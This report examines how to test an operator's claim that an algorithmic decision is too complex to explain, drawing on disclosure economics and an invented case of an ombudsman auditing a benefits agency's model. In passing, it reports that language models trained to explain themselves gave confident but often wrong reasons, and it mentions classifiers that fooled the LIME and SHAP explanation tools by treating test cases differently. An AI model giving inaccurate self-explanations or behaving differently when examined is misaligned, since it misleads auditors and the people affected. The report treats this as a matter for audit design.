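Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts. He argued that some managers have no information and cannot prove it. Investors can't tell them apart from managers with bad news, so they don't assume the worst when a manager is silent, and managers with bad news can hide it. Operators who cannot explain a decision may provide the same cover for operators who could but would rather not.

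### How many claims would be false

Suppose a share *p* of operators could explain their decisions, and the quality an explanation would reveal is spread evenly from 0 (indefensible) to 1 (excellent). The public judges operators that explain by their true quality, and those that claim complexity by the average quality, T, of everyone making that claim. An operator that could explain therefore does so only if its quality is above T.

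Two groups claim complexity. A share 1 − *p* cannot explain, and their average quality is ½. A share *p*T could explain but have something to hide, and their average quality is T/2. So

T = [(1 − *p*) × ½ + *p*T × T/2] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p*T]

The solution is T = √(1 − *p*) ÷ [1 + √(1 − *p*)], and the share of complexity claims that are false is

*p*T ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p*T] = 1 − √(1 − *p*)

| Operators in 100 who could explain | Who cannot | Who could but claim complexity | Share of claims that are false |
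|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 21 | 29% |
| 90 | 10 | 22 | 68% |
| 99 | 1 | 9 | 90% |

As explaining becomes easier, honest claims disappear faster than false ones, so a complexity claim becomes less believable.

Nobody knows how often it is true that a decision is too complex to explain, and the answer depends on the kind of explanation. Almost any operator could give a counterfactual explanation, which says what change to the inputs would have changed the decision, so nearly every claim that this is impossible would be false. Very few operators could give a short account of the whole computation inside a large neural network, so most claims that this is impossible are probably true.

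The percentages also depend on the model's other assumptions. One is that operators care what people think of their silence, but a benefits agency has no customers to lose. Another is that explaining costs nothing. If it costs an operator the equivalent of a tenth of the quality scale, Smith's equations imply that the worst fifth will stay silent even when everyone can explain, so every claim that a decision is too complex to explain will be false. The model also assumes that whatever operators disclose is true and complete. Real operators can choose what to show, like the furnace salesman in *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008), who displays a chart on which one furnace has lower lifetime costs.

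On the other hand, Smith notes that companies publish bad forecasts more often than these models predict, perhaps because they worry about lawsuits or their reputations. That would make false claims rarer. Finally, the model treats an operator that has never looked for an explanation as unable to give one, so the operator's claim counts as true.

### What audits and penalties change

Audits should discourage false claims. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* found that firms withhold less when investors are more likely to learn whether the firm has information. In the example where 90 of 100 operators can explain their decisions, suppose an auditor exposes half of the false claims by showing that those operators could have explained. The number of false claims made falls only from about 22 to 19, but the auditor exposes half of those. About 9 remain alongside the 10 true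 claims, so a claim that survives the audit is roughly as likely to be true as false.

Fines also work if they are large enough. If an operator making a false claim expects to lose a tenth of the quality scale in fines, false claims fall to about 14, or 58 per cent of the total. Eliminating them takes an expected fine of half the scale, because if nobody made false claims, people would rate operators who claimed complexity at ½, and an operator with a worthless system would gain ½ by making the same claim.

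Compensation can have the opposite effect. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models a seller who, if caught hiding information, pays the buyer damages in proportion to the overpayment. Over a wide range of values, raising the damages or the chance of being caught makes sellers disclose less. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a product whose seller says nothing, so staying silent becomes more profitable. If the expected damages are half the overpayment, false claims in the example rise from 22 to 27. This seems less relevant to someone refused a benefit, who isn't setting a price, but it is a reason for caution about schemes that pay customers for undisclosed faults.

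An operator can also avoid a penalty for hiding an explanation by never looking for one. In a working paper from the Nottingham School of Economics, Dahm, González and Porteiro found that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages firms from searching for information. A penalty should therefore apply to operators that fail to search as well as those that conceal what they found.

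### Using results to decide who must explain

Fining false claims requires someone to find them, and outsiders often can't see enough to start looking. In 2026, Cofone and Katherine Strandburg, a law professor at New York University, proposed starting with a system's results. They treat operators as agents of the public who choose a convenient stand-in for what they should measure, and who benefit from hiding a poor choice. Under their proposal, every operator making important decisions would have to publish how its outcomes differ between groups and how often it wrongly refuses or approves people in each.

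If false positives and false negatives are both rare in every group, Cofone and Strandburg see little reason for suspicion. If both are common, or if the errors fall mainly on one group or in one direction, they would presume that the operator must disclose more. The operator could rebut the presumption by justifying the pattern. Criminal courts, for example, deliberately risk acquitting guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones. An overall error rate is not enough, because a system that is wrong about 10 per cent of people might be wrong about 3 per cent of one group and 35 per cent of another.

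Operators often object that people will game a system once they know how it works. Cofone and Strandburg reply that people can generally game only a loose criterion, one they can easily meet without becoming any more deserving. A charity looking for committed staff could safely announce that it wants five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, since hardly anyone would do that just to get the job. People could easily fake commitment if the charity asked for a single ten-hour stint, but that would be a poor criterion even if it were secret. Disclosure can sometimes ruin an excellent criterion, as it would if police identified gang members by watching a hideout and then published its address. Cofone and Strandburg also accept that for middling systems a secret criterion may sometimes be the best available, in which case an auditor or regulator should see it instead of the public.

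Claims of trade secrecy can be tested in a similar way. Secrecy is easiest to defend for an accurate commercial system that cost a lot to develop, and hardest for an inaccurate one or one that a government has already paid a company to design. Neither complexity nor secrecy is a strong reason to withhold outcomes and error rates, which don't reveal the method. Vendors may still dislike publishing them because competitors will see how good the product is, but buyers need to know that too.

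The test has other weaknesses. Outcomes can differ between groups because their circumstances differ, so the operator must be able to rebut the presumption. Measuring errors also requires a standard for the right decision, and a bad standard can hide a fault. The hospital score that underestimated Black patients' needs might have looked fair to anyone who checked only how well it predicted costs. Cofone and Strandburg say that an operator with no error figures has already failed a minimum standard. That is reasonable for an agency that can re-examine old cases, but harsher on a lender that never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

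Skewed results are a reason to require more proof from the operator. They don't show that its claim of complexity is false, so someone still has to test the claim itself.

### Pinning down the claim

From here on, this report uses an invented case. A benefits agency uses a learned model, bought from a vendor, to approve or refuse applications for housing support. The agency refuses Marek's application and tells him the decision is too complex to explain. He complains to an ombudsman, who decides to test that claim.

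She begins by asking the agency to state in writing which explanation is impossible: an account of the computation, the principal reasons for refusing Marek, a change that would have led to approval, or a general description of how the model decides. She also asks who cannot give it and what they have tried.

The agency replies that the vendor told it nobody can give the principal reasons or a general description. It concedes that it could run the model on an altered copy of Marek's file, but it has never done so. The claim is now narrower and rests on hearsay, though it might still be true.

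An agency can defeat later tests by changing what it meant by "too complex to explain". If someone finds a short rule that matches the model's decisions, for instance, the agency can reply that the rule is not a "real" explanation. The ombudsman therefore gets the agency to agree in advance that a description of up to ten lines would count as an explanation if it matched the model on at least 90 per cent of new cases.

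### Comparing it with what the operator tells others

Companies that tell customers a system can't be explained may describe it clearly to buyers, investors or patent offices. UnitedHealth, for example, told a court that it had already produced documents explaining nH Predict. A patent application has to describe an invention well enough for a specialist to reproduce it.

In the invented case, the vendor promises in its sales brochure that caseworkers will see the five main factors behind every decision. Either the vendor can give principal reasons or its brochure is misleading, and the ombudsman can ask which is true. The brochure doesn't prove that the factors are the right ones, because vendors exaggerate in sales material. A patent can also describe a design that the company never used or replaced years ago. If the search finds nothing, the agency's claim gains only weak support, since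 a vendor may have been careful about what it wrote down.

### Fitting a short rule

The ombudsman obtains 10,000 past decisions. An analyst uses 8,000 of them to write a ten-line rule that imitates the model, then tests it on the other 2,000. The rule matches the model's decision in 1,880 cases, so its fidelity is 94 per cent, with a margin of error of about one percentage point.

The rule's 94 per cent match with the model is more impressive when the model's decisions are more varied. The model approved 1,400 of the 2,000 applications, so always guessing "approved" would match it 70 per cent of the time. That guess would be wrong 600 times, while the rule is wrong 120 times. If the model had approved 1,840 applications, always guessing "approved" would have matched it 92 per cent of the time, and a rule with a 94 per cent match would have added very little.

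The analyst also counts the refusals separately, because refused applicants are the ones who want reasons. In 90 of the 120 mismatches, the applicant was refused but the rule would have approved them. The rule therefore reproduces 510 of the 600 refusals, or 85 per cent, but it would have approved Marek.

By the standard the agency accepted, this refutes its claim that nobody can describe in general terms how the model decides. It doesn't prove that the rule uses the same factors as the model, or explain why the model refused Marek.

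Suppose instead that the best rule had scored only 75 per cent. That would be evidence for the agency's claim, though not proof. Its strength would depend on how likely the search was to find a good short rule if one existed. Say the ombudsman initially puts the chance that the claim is false at 68 per cent, as in the example with 90 able operators in 100, and assumes that the claim is false exactly when a good short rule exists. If her analyst's method finds such rules 80 per cent of the time when they exist, its failure to find one lowers the chance to about 30 per cent. If a hurried method finds them only 20 per cent of the time, its failure lowers the chance only to 63 per cent, so an agency that wants to defend its claim has an incentive to pay for the hurried search.

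Someone could also inflate the score by selecting easy cases, or by trying 50 rules on the same 2,000 decisions and reporting the best. A ten-line rule can also hide complexity by referring to "the applicant's risk index" when the index takes another 500 lines to calculate. The ombudsman should draw the sample herself, let the analyst use the 2,000 cases only once, and accept only terms that a clerk could look up in a file.

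### Seeing whether reasons help people predict

The agency still says it cannot give the principal reasons for individual decisions. The ombudsman asks the agency's staff and the vendor to try anyway, then tests the reasons they give with the method researchers use on language models' explanations.

Reviewers see one application with the model's decision, and predict its decision on a second real application that differs in one or two entries. One panel works without the stated reasons and gets 140 of 200 right. Another sees the reasons for the original decision and gets 170 right. The normalized simulatability gain is

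(0.85 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.5

The reasons halved the number of errors, a larger proportional reduction than Mayne and colleagues found for any of the 18 language models they tested. With panels this size, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 23 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be luck. The agency's staff evidently wrote something informative about decisions they had called too complex to explain. But reviewers who had the reasons were still wrong 30 times, and the result doesn't show that the reasons for any particular decision were true or complete.

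The ombudsman should add a third panel that reads reasons written by an outsider who saw only the file and the decision. Mayne and colleagues did something similar when they substituted other models' explanations. If that panel got 165 right, the staff's knowledge of the model would have added little, but the complexity claim would be no better supported.

She could also have the same people guess before and after reading the reasons, as in the two-phase experiments with people and language models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). This avoids comparing two panels that may differ in skill, but people may improve simply because they are looking a second time.

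Mayne and colleagues warn that altering a case one factor at a time misses factors that work together, and that random edits can produce impossible cases, such as a medically inconsistent patient. If the altered case is too different from the original, the test measures the reader's general knowledge. In an example they cite, a model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea compares their weights. That doesn't help the reader predict the model's answer when asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill.

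An agency could also write reasons that are accurate but don help readers predict other cases. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) therefore measures both whether the predictions readers draw from an explanation are right and how widely the explanation applies. Reviewers should be able to answer "can't tell", and the ombudsman should count those answers. She should also choose the altered cases without showing them to whoever writes the reasons.

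The normalized figure can mislead when the cases are easy. If reviewers got 190 of 200 right without the reasons and 192 with them, a difference of two cases would produce a gain of 0.2.

Explanations that help on average can still mislead people about one factor. When Mayne and colleagues had models predict people's incomes, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead everyone trying to predict the models' answers if the person's education level had changed. Changes in sex, race or age made no such difference. The ombudsman should check which entries differed in the cases reviewers got wrong.

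A gain of zero would be harder to interpret. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied this test to language models' explanations of their mistakes and odd behaviour on open-ended prompts. The original models' explanations did not help predictors. After being trained to explain themselves, the models gave confident, specific reasons that were often wrong. These reasons helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. A failed test may therefore reflect bad reasons, unsuitable reviewers or a decision that is hard to explain. Using both novices and experienced caseworkers as reviewers would help the ombudsman find out which.

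### Inspecting the system in confidence

Marek still has no explanation. The ombudsman asks to examine the model, and the vendor objects that it is proprietary. Cofone suggests asking exactly what a particular disclosure would compromise. The vendor is worried about competitors, so a specialist signs a confidentiality agreement and examines the model on the vendor's computer.

The vendor could give her a tidied-up copy of the model, so she first runs 500 logged applications through the copy she receives and confirms that it gives the recorded decisions. She then changes the entries in Marek's file one at a time. When she changes the start of his tenancy from two months ago to two years ago, the model approves him. Marek has in fact lived there for two years, but the agency had recorded the date he renewed his lease as the start of his tenancy. The explanation takes one sentence, and he can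 prove the mistake with his old lease.

This shows that the recorded date made the difference given everything else in his file. It doesn't show that the date would matter for anyone else, or that no other change would have worked. If no single change had led to approval, the specialist could have tried pairs. If no pair worked, the agency could fairly say that no small change among those she tried would have helped Marek. That would be evidence that his refusal depended on many things at once.

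A model that matches 500 old decisions might still treat artificial test cases differently, as the classifiers that fooled LIME and SHAP did. The specialist can make this harder by taking the altered values from real applications and mixing her tests with the agency's ordinary work.

### Asking for error rates whatever the answer

Whether or not the complexity claim is true, the ombudsman asks how often the model is wrong. The agency has no figures, so she gets experienced caseworkers to reassess 400 past applications without seeing the model's decisions.

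| | Model approved | Model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers find the applicant entitled | 266 | 30 |
| Caseworkers find the applicant not entitled | 14 | 90 |

The agency could truthfully say that 89 per cent of its decisions were right, or that it refused only 10 per cent of the people who were entitled to support. Marek might care more that 25 per cent of its refusals were wrong. The ombudsman should ask for all four counts, since an operator that reports a single percentage will probably choose the most flattering one.

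She should also ask for the counts by group. Suppose 40 of the 120 refused people applied on paper and 80 applied online, and that 18 of the paper refusals (45 per cent) and 12 of the online refusals (15 per cent) were wrong. Under the test that Cofone and Strandburg propose, the agency would now have to justify the difference or disclose more about the model. The cause might be innocent, such as clerks misreading handwriting, but the agency would have to find it and fix it.

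Error rates can be misleading if the caseworkers make the same mistakes as the model or work from the same faulty records. A caseworker who saw only Marek's file, with its wrong tenancy date, would have refused him too. The ombudsman therefore needs to contact the applicants in at least some of the 400 cases and check their documents.
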